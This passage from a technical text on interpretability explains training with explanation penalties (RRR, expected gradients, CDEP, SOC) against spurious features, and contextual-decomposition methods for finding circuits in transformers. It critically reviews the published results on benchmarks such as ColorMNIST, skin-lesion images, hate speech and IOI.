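The methods described so far explain a network after training. If an explanation shows that a network relies on the coloured patches next to benign skin lesions, its developers will usually want to remove that reliance. One way is to add an explanation penalty to the training, which raises the loss whenever the network's attributions differ from what a person specified.

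### One loss, three kinds of explanation

Rieger and colleagues write the general form as

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X), y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X), \text{expl}_X\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. In the second, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ stands for the network's attributions and $\text{expl}_X$ for the targets a person supplies, such as zero for a skin patch. λ sets the weight of the explanation error.

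Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use input gradients as the explanation. Their method goes by the initials RRR. A person supplies a mask $A$, with $A_{nd} = 1$ if input $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2$$

where $p_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. RRR shrinks gradients where the mask is 1 and makes no demands elsewhere, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant input should be.

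The logarithm keeps the penalty from fading when the network is confident. With two classes, the inner derivative equals $(1 - 2p)$ times the gradient of the logit. If the network gives one class a probability of 0.98, the inner derivative is still 96% as large as the logit gradient, whereas the gradient of the probability itself would be only 2% as large. But the penalty vanishes at $p = 0.5$, no matter how strongly the logit depends on the masked input.

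Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, start from integrated gradients. That method needs a baseline and 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example, which is too slow to repeat at every training step. Their version, expected gradients, uses randomly drawn training examples $x'$ as baselines and a random point α on the path:

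$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

During training, one random draw per example is enough because the errors average out over many steps. The exact scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines.

Erion and colleagues also penalize relations between scores, which requires no target for any single input. In one experiment, a neural network predicted how leukaemia patients' tumour cells would respond to drugs. The penalty pushed interacting genes towards similar scores, which improved the predictions. A penalty based on a randomly rewired gene network brought no significant improvement, so the benefit came from the biological knowledge and not just from having a penalty.

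The third choice is contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), by Rieger and colleagues. It penalizes β, the part of the output that contextual decomposition credits to a group of inputs $S$:

$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - \text{expl}_{x_{i,S}} \big\rVert_1$$

Each example can have several groups, and a group can be one pixel, a word or a whole image region.

Choosing λ is hard for all three methods. Developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on validation data, but if those data contain the same spurious feature as the training data, accuracy may be highest with no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal. In their test, missing this balance by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ, the penalty outweighed the labels and the network predicted no better than chance.

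### Why gradient penalties need second derivatives

Training adjusts each weight using the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. If the loss contains a gradient, the optimizer has to differentiate twice. For example, in the small network $f = v \cdot \text{ReLU}(wx)$, where $x$ is the unwanted input and the ReLU is active, the gradient with respect to $x$ is $vw$, so a squared gradient penalty on the output is $(vw)^2$. Reducing this penalty by adjusting $w$ requires the derivative of $vw$ with respect to $w$, which is a second derivative of $f$, taken first with respect to $x$ and then $w$.

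For the same network, β is $vwx$. Contextual decomposition computes this value during the forward pass, like any other activation, so the optimizer differentiates it once.

Ross and colleagues trained ReLU networks with RRR, a gradient penalty. Rieger and colleagues are therefore too strict in practice when they write that gradient penalties require every component of the network to be twice differentiable. In a ReLU network, second derivatives with respect to two inputs are zero almost everywhere, which is why integrated Hessians fail, but second derivatives with respect to an input and a weight are usually nonzero. The practical drawback of gradient penalties is the extra computation and memory they require.

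CDEP saves more computation when developers fine-tune only the last layers of an existing network. They can compute β and γ up to the frozen layers once per image and store them. A gradient penalty still requires differentiating the output with respect to the pixels, through the frozen layers, at every training step.

### Penalizing pixels but not shapes

Because β belongs to a group, CDEP can suppress the scores of single pixels and leave larger groups alone. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows how this is possible. A ReLU network can compute it as

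$$\min(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12\big[x_1 + x_2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)\big]$$

With inputs 1 and 3, the output is 1. Under the convolutional rules, the first input alone has an attribution of ½(1 − 1 − 0) = 0, the second alone has ½(3 − 0 − 3) = 0, and the pair has ½(4 − 0 − 2) = 1. Because both single-input attributions are already zero, penalizing them does not change this function.

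Gradient penalties cannot make that distinction. The gradient for the first input is 1, so RRR would penalize it. Expected gradients has a similar problem. Its scores add up to the change in output, so if every pixel's score is zero for every image, the output never changes.

Rieger and colleagues tested this on ColorMNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits that gives each digit its own colour in the training set and inverts the colours in the test set. A single pixel shows the colour but not the shape, so they penalized the β of individual pixels. They sampled new pixels for each batch from where digits usually appear.

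DecoyMNIST, which Ross and colleagues devised, is a simpler task. Each image has a small grey square in a random corner, and its shade reveals the digit in the training set but not in the test set. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, which Rieger and colleagues averaged over thirty runs:

| Task | No penalty | RRR | Expected gradients | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 31.0 |
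| DecoyMNIST | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 |

On DecoyMNIST, all three methods remove the unwanted feature, which sits in a few known pixels that carry no other information. On ColorMNIST, only CDEP beats the 10% accuracy of random guessing. Expected gradients reaches 10% only when the penalty is strong enough to make the network give the same answer for every image, as the sum of the method's scores implies.

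Even with CDEP, the network misclassified more than two thirds of the recoloured digits, so it still relied heavily on colour. Converting the images to greyscale would solve the task completely. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge this and present ColorMNIST as a toy example for measuring reliance on a known feature.

### Skin lesions

The skin-lesion photographs are a more realistic test. To find the patches without manual labelling, Rieger and colleagues split each photograph into segments of similar colour and flagged those that differed strongly from what they call the typical Caucasian skin tone. This rule could work poorly on darker skin. They then trained the last layers of a VGG-16 network, setting the target attribution for the patches to zero.

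Precision is the share of cancer predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of cancers that the network finds. F1 combines the two into one number, which is high only if both are high. AUC measures how well the network ranks malignant lesions above benign ones. All figures are averages over three runs:

| Training | F1, images without patches | AUC, images without patches | F1, all images | AUC, all images |
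|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, without the patch images | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| RRR | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

CDEP raises F1 on images without patches by 0.05, but leaving the patched images out of training also raises it by 0.03. The 0.02 difference is small given that there were three runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.012. It may arise because a model trained with CDEP can still learn from the rest of each patched image.

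The result for RRR is weak evidence about gradient penalties. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use batches of 16 images, a higher learning rate made training fail numerically, and they could not search widely for better settings. They conclude that penalizing gradients interferes with learning relevant features, but a poorly tuned run would produce the same result.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the test set contains no melanomas next to patches, which is the dangerous case. Pasting patches onto photographs of cancers would have tested this directly. Heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method the penalty did not use, provide some indirect evidence, since the patches matter less in them after training with CDEP.

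The lesion experiment revealed a second spurious feature. Doctors often lay a ruler beside a lesion they believe is cancerous, and rulers appear in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Both the ordinary network and the one trained with CDEP learned to use the rulers, which the CDEP penalty had not been set up to cover.

### Film reviews and criminal risk scores

In an experiment on film reviews, Rieger and colleagues planted words that indicated the label in the training set but not in the test set, and they penalized an LSTM for using them. In the first version of the data, every positive training review contained the word "text" and every negative one the word "video". In the others, the choice between "the" and "a", or between "she" and "he", indicated the label.

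| Misleading words | Share of training reviews affected | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "text" / "video" | 100% | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "a" / "the" | 27% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" / "he" | 2% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The last row covers only test reviews that contain one of the pronouns. The penalty improved accuracy substantially but probably did not restore it to normal, since the LSTMs in earlier experiments on these reviews reached about 86%. Rieger and colleagues did not compare CDEP with deleting the planted words, which is the obvious alternative when a list of them is already available.

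The penalty can also ask for more reliance on a feature. COMPAS is a data set of American defendants, and the task is to predict who will commit another crime within two years. Rieger and colleagues looked at defendants who did not, and measured how many of them the model would nevertheless have recommended for incarceration:

| Training | Accuracy | Wrongly recommended, black defendants | Wrongly recommended, white defendants |
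|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Race hidden from the model | 68.5% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| CDEP, raising the importance of race | 68.8% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Hiding race barely narrows the gap, because race is related to other inputs such as age. Rieger and colleagues instead used CDEP to encourage the network to use race and its interactions, so that it could learn how the other inputs mean different things in the two groups. Both error rates fell, but the gap between the groups was 0.19 with CDEP and 0.21 with race hidden, a difference well within the variation between runs.

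### The dispute over speed

Rieger and colleagues left expected gradients out of the lesion experiment because they found it far too slow and memory-intensive. In a later revision of their paper, Erion and colleagues attribute this to an error in the CDEP team's implementation of the method. They reran the lesion task with the published CDEP code, training all of VGG-16, and found that expected gradients and RRR both ran faster and used less memory than CDEP. On their graphics card, CDEP could process at most four images at a time.

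They attribute CDEP's reported speed to frozen layers and stored scores. They also suspect that the CDEP team drew too many baselines per example, when one would have been enough. The timings that Rieger and colleagues themselves report for DecoyMNIST, where they trained the full network, support part of the reply:

| | No penalty | RRR | Expected gradients | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per pass over the data | 4.7 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
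| Peak memory (GB) | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.068 |

CDEP is slower than RRR here and uses the most memory. Singh and colleagues nevertheless repeat in their 2021 review that CDEP is often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than gradient-based methods. That can hold only under particular conditions, of which Erion and colleagues name three: few groups to score, only part of the network to train, and an architecture that already has decomposition rules. If every pixel needs its own score, CDEP requires one extra pass per pixel.

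The reply settles the question of speed but not accuracy. It reports no F1 or AUC for expected gradients on the lesions and does not dispute that CDEP did better on ColorMNIST.

### When a low score hides continued reliance

An explanation penalty pushes a feature's attribution score down during training, but it doesn't guarantee that the network relies less on that feature, as an example with two identical features shows.

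Suppose that every patch in the lesion photographs casts a shadow. In the training data the two always appear together, so $x_1$ (patch) and $x_2$ (shadow) are both 1 or both 0. The network adds $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ to the logit for "benign", with both weights at 1. A person then penalizes the patch but does not think of the shadow. The penalty drives $w_1$ to 0, and the prediction error pushes $w_2$ up to make good the loss:

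| | Weight of patch | Weight of shadow | Score of patch | Added to the logit when both appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The explanation now looks clean, but the network makes exactly the same prediction as before for every photograph in the collection. Changing the attribution method would not help, since the gradient, the expected gradient and β are all proportional to $w_1$ here. Occlusion would reveal the problem only if it covered the shadow as well as the patch, because covering the patch alone no longer changes the output.

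Putting the patch and its shadow into one group fixes this problem, but the group's β is $w_1 + w_2$, which can be zero even when the weights are not, as with 5 and −5. These weights cancel when the two features appear together, but a patch without a shadow adds 5 to the logit. Penalizing each member as well as the group prevents this.

Ross and colleagues saw networks change rules in this way. They made small images that a network could classify by checking either whether the four corners had the same colour or whether three pixels in the top row had different colours. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. With a penalty on the corners, they switched to the top-row rule, and at intermediate penalties they used a mixture. The top-row rule was legitimate, but the loss would have been just as low with an illegitimate one.

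A network can also satisfy a penalty without switching to another feature. RRR penalizes the slope only at the training examples. If a spurious feature $s$ is either 0 or 1 in the data, the function $3s^2 - 2s^3$ is flat at both values, so its gradient penalty is zero. Yet the output rises by 1 when $s$ goes from 0 to 1. Expected gradients would detect this because it also measures the slope between the two values.

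CDEP also has a loophole, created by its rule for dividing biases. When one unit computes the earlier function $x_1 + x_2 + 2$ at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = -1$, $x_2$ gets a score of −0.5. If the network instead adds 1 to each input before summing them, the score of $x_2$ becomes −1 + 1 = 0. The function is the same, so the network still depends on $x_2$ as much as before. Training may not find this solution, but the loss does not prevent it.

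Erion and colleagues encountered a related problem with a penalty that makes the scores of neighbouring pixels similar. A network can lower this penalty by making all scores tiny, without changing its predictions, so they divided the scores by their standard deviation before applying the penalty.

### Changing the inputs instead of the scores

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) generalize the problem with flat spots. For a simplified model with two inputs, they prove that even if the gradient is zero at every training point, the output can still change as the irrelevant input moves further away. The lower limit on this change shrinks only if the whole function is very smooth. Strong smoothing can remove the reliance on the irrelevant input, but it may also blur distinctions the network needs.

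A small neural network behaved the same way. With a gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the irrelevant input near each training point but curved between the points. It became straight only with a heavy penalty on large weights as well.

Their alternative uses the same mask $m$ of irrelevant inputs, but changes those inputs during training and requires the prediction to stay correct:

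$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big)\Big\}$$

Here ℓ is the prediction error and κ limits the size of the change ε. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, but it can be approximated in three ways. The first averages over random changes, the second searches step by step for a bad change, and the third calculates upper and lower bounds on the logits for all permitted changes at once. The third is fast but works only for small networks. In the two-input example, it produced nearly straight boundaries without any smoothing.

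This approach tests what the penalty is supposed to achieve, since the loss now depends on predictions for altered inputs. It has trouble when there are many irrelevant inputs, however. Heo and colleagues work out a linear model in which $D$ irrelevant inputs each equal the correct answer exactly, while one relevant input equals it with some noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random changes, the weights are

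$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D + K} \text{ each}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D + K}$$

With $K = 10$, the relevant input gets 91% of the total weight when there is one irrelevant input, but only 10% when there are 90. When the model averages many copies of the same information, independent random changes to the copies mostly cancel out, so the model can safely keep using them.

Heo and colleagues combine gradient penalties with altered inputs because the two methods have different weaknesses. They report that the combination cut the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method. It does not solve the problem of the shadow, though. If the mask covers only the patch, training changes only the patch, and the network can again rely on the shadow.

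### Hate speech and the names of groups

Language is harder, because the same word can be misleading in one sentence and essential in another. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin et al., 2020) found that BERT classifiers treated words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" as signs of hate speech in themselves. One classifier flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic conflict in Africa. But a classifier that ignores these words will miss posts that are hateful only because of the group they attack.

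They penalized the sampling and occlusion (SOC) scores of a list $S$ of such words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} [\phi(w)]^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary prediction error and $\phi(w)$ is the word's effect, averaged over sampled neighbouring words. Suppose a group's name raises the hate score by 2 next to an insult and lowers it by 2 next to neutral words. If the sampled contexts contain equal numbers of both, the SOC score is 0 and there is no penalty. An ordinary occlusion penalty would penalize the name's effect in both contexts, which would discourage the classifier from using the combination of name and insult.

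The main training data were about 24,000 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. To measure false alarms, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the listed words and assumed none of them is hate speech. A classifier that never predicts hate would score 100% on these articles, so the score is informative only alongside the F1 on Gab posts.

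Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated most of the experiment with the original code. Both sets of results are in per cent:

| Method | F1 on Gab, original | F1 on Gab, rerun | News articles correct, original | News articles correct, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 57.8 | 89.8 | 84.4 |
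| Occlusion penalty | 64.1 | 56.5 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 64.2 | 83.2 | 74.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | – | 90.1 | – |

In the original results, the classifier labels about 90% of the news articles correctly whether the words are deleted or the stronger SOC penalty is used, but F1 is three points higher with the penalty. Plain occlusion gives results similar to deletion on both measures, as one would expect if it stops the classifier from using the words in combination.

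In the rerun, the weaker SOC penalty again improved on plain BERT, by about four points on each measure. However, all but one of the scores in the table were lower than in the original, and the standard deviation between runs for these two methods ranged from 3.4 to 7.1 points. Purohit and colleagues did not report results for the stronger penalty on Gab, where the trade-off had looked best in the original.

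Purohit and colleagues did test the strong penalty on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. In the original study, the penalty raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4%. In the rerun, accuracy fell slightly, from 91.9% to 90.9%. They still count the Stormfront improvements among the claims they reproduced, but their own figures for the news articles do not support this.

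They also added a Twitter data set, on which F1 rose from 51.6% for plain BERT to 66.4% with the SOC penalty and 69.1% with the occlusion penalty. The experiments reasonably support penalizing group names, but give only weak evidence that SOC is the better score for doing so.

Kennedy and colleagues also report that after training, the group names became less important and words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" became more important. They measured importance with SOC, the same score they had penalized, so the drop for the group names was almost inevitable. The results on news articles are better evidence because they test the model's predictions.

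*ER-Test* (2022) evaluates a related penalty that pushes a language model to focus on the words people consider relevant to the answer. Across two tasks and six data sets, such penalties had little effect on performance when the test data resembled the training data, but could improve it substantially on other data. They sometimes helped even when people had marked the relevant words in only a few examples. This makes sense because relying on a spurious feature does not hurt performance as long as the feature keeps predicting the label. Explanation penalties should therefore be judged on data that differs from the training data.

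### Editing or reweighting the data

Developers can often deal with a spurious feature without attributions. They can drop the affected examples, delete the feature, or reweight the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Dropping examples improved results on the lesion images by more than half as much as CDEP did. Converting the images to greyscale would work better than every penalty on ColorMNIST. These methods are also easier to check than a penalty because developers can inspect the edited data.

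Reweighting needs counterexamples, which here are malignant images with patches. Suppose a collection has 1,000 benign lesions, half of them with patches, and 100 malignant ones, of which 10 have patches. To make patches equally common in both classes, each malignant image with a patch must count nine times as much as one without. Ten images then carry half the weight of their class, and the network may simply memorise them. The actual collection has no malignant images with patches, so reweighting can make patches equally common in both classes only by giving the patched benign images zero weight, which is the same as dropping them. An explanation penalty still works without counterexamples, which is its clearest advantage.

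The methods also differ in what a person has to know about the spurious feature:

| Method | What it must know |
|---|---|
| RRR | Which inputs to ignore in each marked example |
| Expected gradients | A target for each input, or a relation between the scores of several inputs |
| CDEP | Which group of inputs to score in each example, and its target |
| SOC penalty | A list of words, plus a language model that can supply realistic contexts |
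| Training on changed inputs | Which inputs to change, and how far |
| Dropping examples | Which examples contain the feature |
| Deleting the feature | Where the feature is, and that the task never requires it |
| Reweighting | Which examples contain the feature, with enough counterexamples in each class |

The annotations don't have to cover the whole data set. Ross and colleagues switched their network from using the corners to using the top row by annotating about 5% of the images, or just 50 images (0.2%) if every training batch included some of them.

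All of these methods require someone to have noticed the feature first, so none would have caught the rulers beside the lesions. Ross and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that needs no annotations. They train a network, mask the inputs with the largest gradients, train a second network under that mask, and repeat. Each round forces the next network to find different evidence, and an expert can then choose among the networks. On DecoyMNIST, the second network stopped relying on the grey squares and reached normal accuracy. By the last round, some networks relied on the squares again, so the expert would still have to recognise the right explanation.

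## Using contextual decomposition to find circuits

To find circuits, Hsu and colleagues apply CD-T to the outputs of attention heads instead of to input words.

### Nodes, edges and faithfulness

Circuit research treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are its components, usually attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Each component adds its output to a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, and later components read from that sum, so each component has an edge to every component in later layers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a subset of these nodes and edges. A circuit explains a task faithfully if ablating everything outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged.

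Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries little or no information about the current input. *CircuitKIT* (2026) lists the options as zero, an average, and the value from another input. The choice matters in a task such as indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over similar sentences with random names. This keeps what the head contributes to any sentence of this form and removes the information about which name appears twice. Zero ablation removes both, so it can damage the model in ways unrelated to the names.

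The faithfulness ratio measures how much of the model's performance a circuit $C$ recovers:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average task score, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all heads ablated. For IOI, the task score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. If the full model scores 4, the ablated model scores 1, and the circuit scores 3.4, faithfulness is $(3.4 - 1)/(4 - 1) = 0.8$.

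The ratio can exceed 1 because some heads lower the task score. A circuit without them might score 4.6, giving a faithfulness of 1.2. Such a circuit is better at the task than the model, but it describes the model less well. The aim is therefore to find a circuit with a ratio of 1 and as few nodes as possible.

A circuit can have a ratio of 1 and still omit heads that matter. If one omitted head adds 2 to the score and another subtracts 2, ablating both leaves the score unchanged, although ablating either one alone would change it.

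### Activation patching and its approximations

Many discovery methods compare two prompts, a clean one on which the model performs the task and a corrupted one that changes the relevant detail. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, inserts a component's activation from the other, and measures how much the task score changes. Researchers originally chose by hand which components to test next.

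ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the search. It works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time. ACDC deletes an edge if patching it changes the output by less than a set threshold. Each test requires running the model, and even GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, has tens of thousands of edges.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), by Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy, replaces these runs with a linear estimate. If $a$ is an activation on the clean prompt and $a'$ the same activation on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of the patch is

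$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

For an edge, the difference is measured at the earlier component's output, and the gradient is taken at the later component's input. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give both values for all edges at once.

EAP's estimate has the same weakness as gradient times input. In the earlier function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, moving $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. The choice of metric can cause the same problem. The KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output probabilities are from the clean ones, is at its minimum on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.

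EAP-IG, which Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov introduced in 2024, borrows the remedy from integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over $K$ inputs on the line from the corrupted prompt's embeddings $x'$ to the clean prompt's embeddings $x$:

$$(a' - a)^\top\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{k}{K}(x - x')}$$

In the example, the estimate approaches the correct value of −1 as $K$ grows. The method needs about $K$ times as many gradient calculations as EAP.

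### The CD-T search

CD-T splits a head's output into its average and its departure from that average. If $a_x(s)$ is the activation of head $s$ on prompt $x$ and $\mu(s)$ is its mean over a comparison dataset, the search starts with

$$\beta_s = a_x(s) - \mu(s), \qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s)$$

so β is exactly what mean ablation would remove from the head. The decomposition rules, including those for attention, then carry both parts forward to a set of target nodes $T$. The relevance of the head to these targets is

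$$R(s,T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\lVert\beta_t\rVert_1}{\lVert\gamma_t\rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Take the model's output as the target.
2. Split the output of each head upstream of the target, carry the two parts forward, and compute the head's relevance.
3. Add the highest-ranking heads to the circuit.
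4. Drop any head whose removal raises the circuit's task score, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. Stop if the circuit performs about as well as the full model or has stopped improving. Otherwise, make the newly found heads the targets and return to step 2.

The user chooses how many heads to add in step 3. Hsu and colleagues varied the cut-off between the top 10% and the top 1% in their experiments. They also divided each score by the average for its layer, because scores from different layers can differ in size for purely numerical reasons.

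The relevance formula ignores sign. If a head contributes β = (2, −1) to a target where γ = (4, 2), its relevance is 3/6 = 0.5. A head that contributes (−2, 1) for the same γ also gets 0.5, although it pushes the target the opposite way. When the target is the model's output, one can instead use the task score of β, which has a sign. Hsu and colleagues see some benefit in ignoring sign, because the ranking then also includes heads that work against the correct answer. The IOI circuit contains two such heads, called negative name movers.

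As written in the paper's pseudocode, step 4 undoes this benefit. If a head lowers the task score, removing it raises the score, so the rule discards these negative heads and can push faithfulness above 1. The main text describes a different rule, which removes the heads with the smallest effect, and says that pruning was sometimes unnecessary. A better fit for the stated aim would be to keep any head whose removal moves the circuit's score away from the model's.

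The ratio also depends heavily on γ. In the earlier attention example, cancellation left β at 3 and γ at 0, so the ratio would be infinite. Complete cancellation is unlikely across a long activation vector, but partial cancellation can still inflate a head's rank.

That example also shows that β can differ from the effect of ablation. Assume, for simplicity, that the relevant and irrelevant parts of the queries and keys do not interact. Removing the relevant part changes the attention weights to ¼ and ¾ and the values to 0 and 2, so the output falls from 3 to 1.5. This drop of 1.5 is half of β, which is 3. CD-T avoids EAP's linear approximation, but it does not compute the effect of ablation exactly.

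### Three tasks with known circuits

Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on three tasks for which other researchers had already found circuits by hand:

| Task | What the model must predict | Model | Heads in the manual circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The name that appears only once | GPT-2 small | 26 |
| Greater-than | A later year, after "lasted from the year 17YY to the year 17" | GPT-2 small | 8 |
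| Docstring completion | The next variable name in the documentation of a Python function | Four-layer model without MLPs | 8 |

They measured agreement with the manual circuits by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen head from the manual circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head outside it. CD-T averaged 97% across the three tasks. If that figure held for the greater-than task, a head in the manual circuit would rank below about four of the 136 heads outside it, on average.

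CD-T took seconds, while ACDC often took hours and did not achieve a better AUC on any task. EAP ran about as fast as CD-T, and its AUC was only slightly lower on IOI and greater-than. Hsu and colleagues attribute CD-T's lead to negative heads and to backup heads, which can take over when others are ablated.

CD-T's speed is limited because it needs a separate pass, roughly equivalent to one model run, for each head on each prompt, while EAP scores all edges at once. On GPT-2 small, scoring all 144 heads against the output on 25 IOI prompts takes 3,600 passes. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of nodes, so splitting every head by its position in a 15-token sentence multiplies it by 15.

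CD-T also has the advantage of splitting heads by position, which EAP as tested does not support and which would take ACDC impractically long. This matters for IOI, where a head can be useful at the second "John" but not elsewhere. The most faithful IOI circuit that CD-T found consists of heads at particular positions.

### How small and how faithful the circuits are

The best circuits contain 0.4% of the nodes for IOI, 5.5% for greater-than and 31.3% for docstring completion. These percentages have different bases. For IOI, each head at each position is a separate node, so a 15-token sentence has 2,160 nodes, and 0.4% of them is about nine. For greater-than, the nodes are whole heads, and the circuit contains eight of 144, as many as the manual circuit.

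For docstring completion, 31.3% corresponds to ten of 32 heads. The published list has ten entries, but one head appears twice, so it contains only nine distinct heads. Five of these are in the eight-head manual circuit, and three more are in an extended version that the original researchers made by adding heads that improved performance.

The task scores show how these circuits compare with the manual ones:

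| | Greater-than, score | Greater-than, correct | Docstring, score | Docstring, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.817 | 99.2% | 3.661 | 100% |
| Manual circuit | 0.768 | 98.9% | 2.884 | 54% |
| Extended manual circuit | – | – | 3.524 | 66% |
| CD-T circuit | 0.761 | 98.1% | 3.235 | 57% |

The greater-than score is the probability assigned to later years minus the probability assigned to earlier ones. The docstring score is the logit of the correct variable minus the highest logit of any other variable in the function. Hsu and colleagues excluded the 35% to 40% of docstring examples that the full model got wrong, which is why its accuracy is 100%.

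The docstring score is −2.095 with all heads ablated, so the CD-T circuit's faithfulness is (3.235 + 2.095)/(3.661 + 2.095), or 0.93. But the circuit gives the right answer in only 57% of the cases that the full model gets right. The faithfulness ratio alone would suggest a much closer match, because an average score can stay high when the circuit does well on some examples and fails on others.

Hsu and colleagues also added heads one by one in order of importance and ablated the rest. CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks. But the manual circuits were more faithful than circuits of the same size from either method. Mean ablation gave more faithful CD-T circuits than zero ablation on greater-than and docstring completion, and similarly faithful ones on IOI.

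The CD-T circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of the sampled random circuits, even when the random circuits contained up to about 60% of the model's nodes for IOI and greater-than, or 80% for docstring completion. The paper's abstract describes the circuits as "80% more faithful than random circuits", which could be misread as saying that their faithfulness was 1.8 times as high. The result makes it unlikely that CD-T found its circuits by luck, but the test is fairly easy to pass because a random selection will usually leave out some head that is needed for the task. The sampling was also repeated only ten times, so the 80% is a rough estimate.

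### Limits of the comparison

A manual circuit is an imperfect standard, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers who found it may have missed heads or included unnecessary ones, and a method that corrected their mistakes would score lower. In the docstring result, for example, three of the CD-T heads outside the eight-head reference count as errors in the AUC, even though they belong to the extended circuit, which performs better.

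The printed reference for IOI may also contain an error. It includes head 0 of layer 11, but the paper's own analysis names head 10 of that layer as a negative name mover. If the experiment used the printed list, CD-T lost credit for finding a correct head.

That analysis followed the roles in the manual IOI circuit. The first round found the name movers, which copy a name to the output, along with the two negative name movers and some of the backup name movers. The next round found three heads that suppress the repeated name. Tracing back from those, Hsu and colleagues found three of the four heads that detect repetition by induction, but found head 10 of layer 5 instead of the fourth. The results agree well with the manual circuit, but they used the manual analysis to decide which positions to search, so the agreement does not show that the automatic search would have found the same route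 without that guidance.

The comparison with other methods is narrow. Hsu and colleagues did not run EAP-IG, saying that it performs about as well as EAP on these tasks and takes longer. They also ran ACDC and EAP on whole nodes, although both methods can select individual edges. A node-level circuit shows that two heads matter, but not whether one feeds into the other. CD-T's scores combine a head's direct effect on a target with its effects through other components.

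All the circuits contain only attention heads. In the two GPT-2 tasks, every MLP stays active, so a circuit with "5.5% of nodes" has 5.5% of the heads and all twelve MLPs. The original greater-than study also removed most of the MLPs, and its circuit still scored 0.727. CD-T can in principle score MLPs, but these experiments do not show how well it does so.

The claim that CD-T requires no manually crafted examples also needs qualifying. Each experiment takes its mean activations from a special dataset. The IOI dataset replaces the three name tokens with random names, the greater-than dataset contains sentences with impossible completions, and the docstring completion dataset has scrambled variable names. CD-T does not need a matched partner for every prompt, but someone still has to decide what should vary.

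### A circuit for pathology reports

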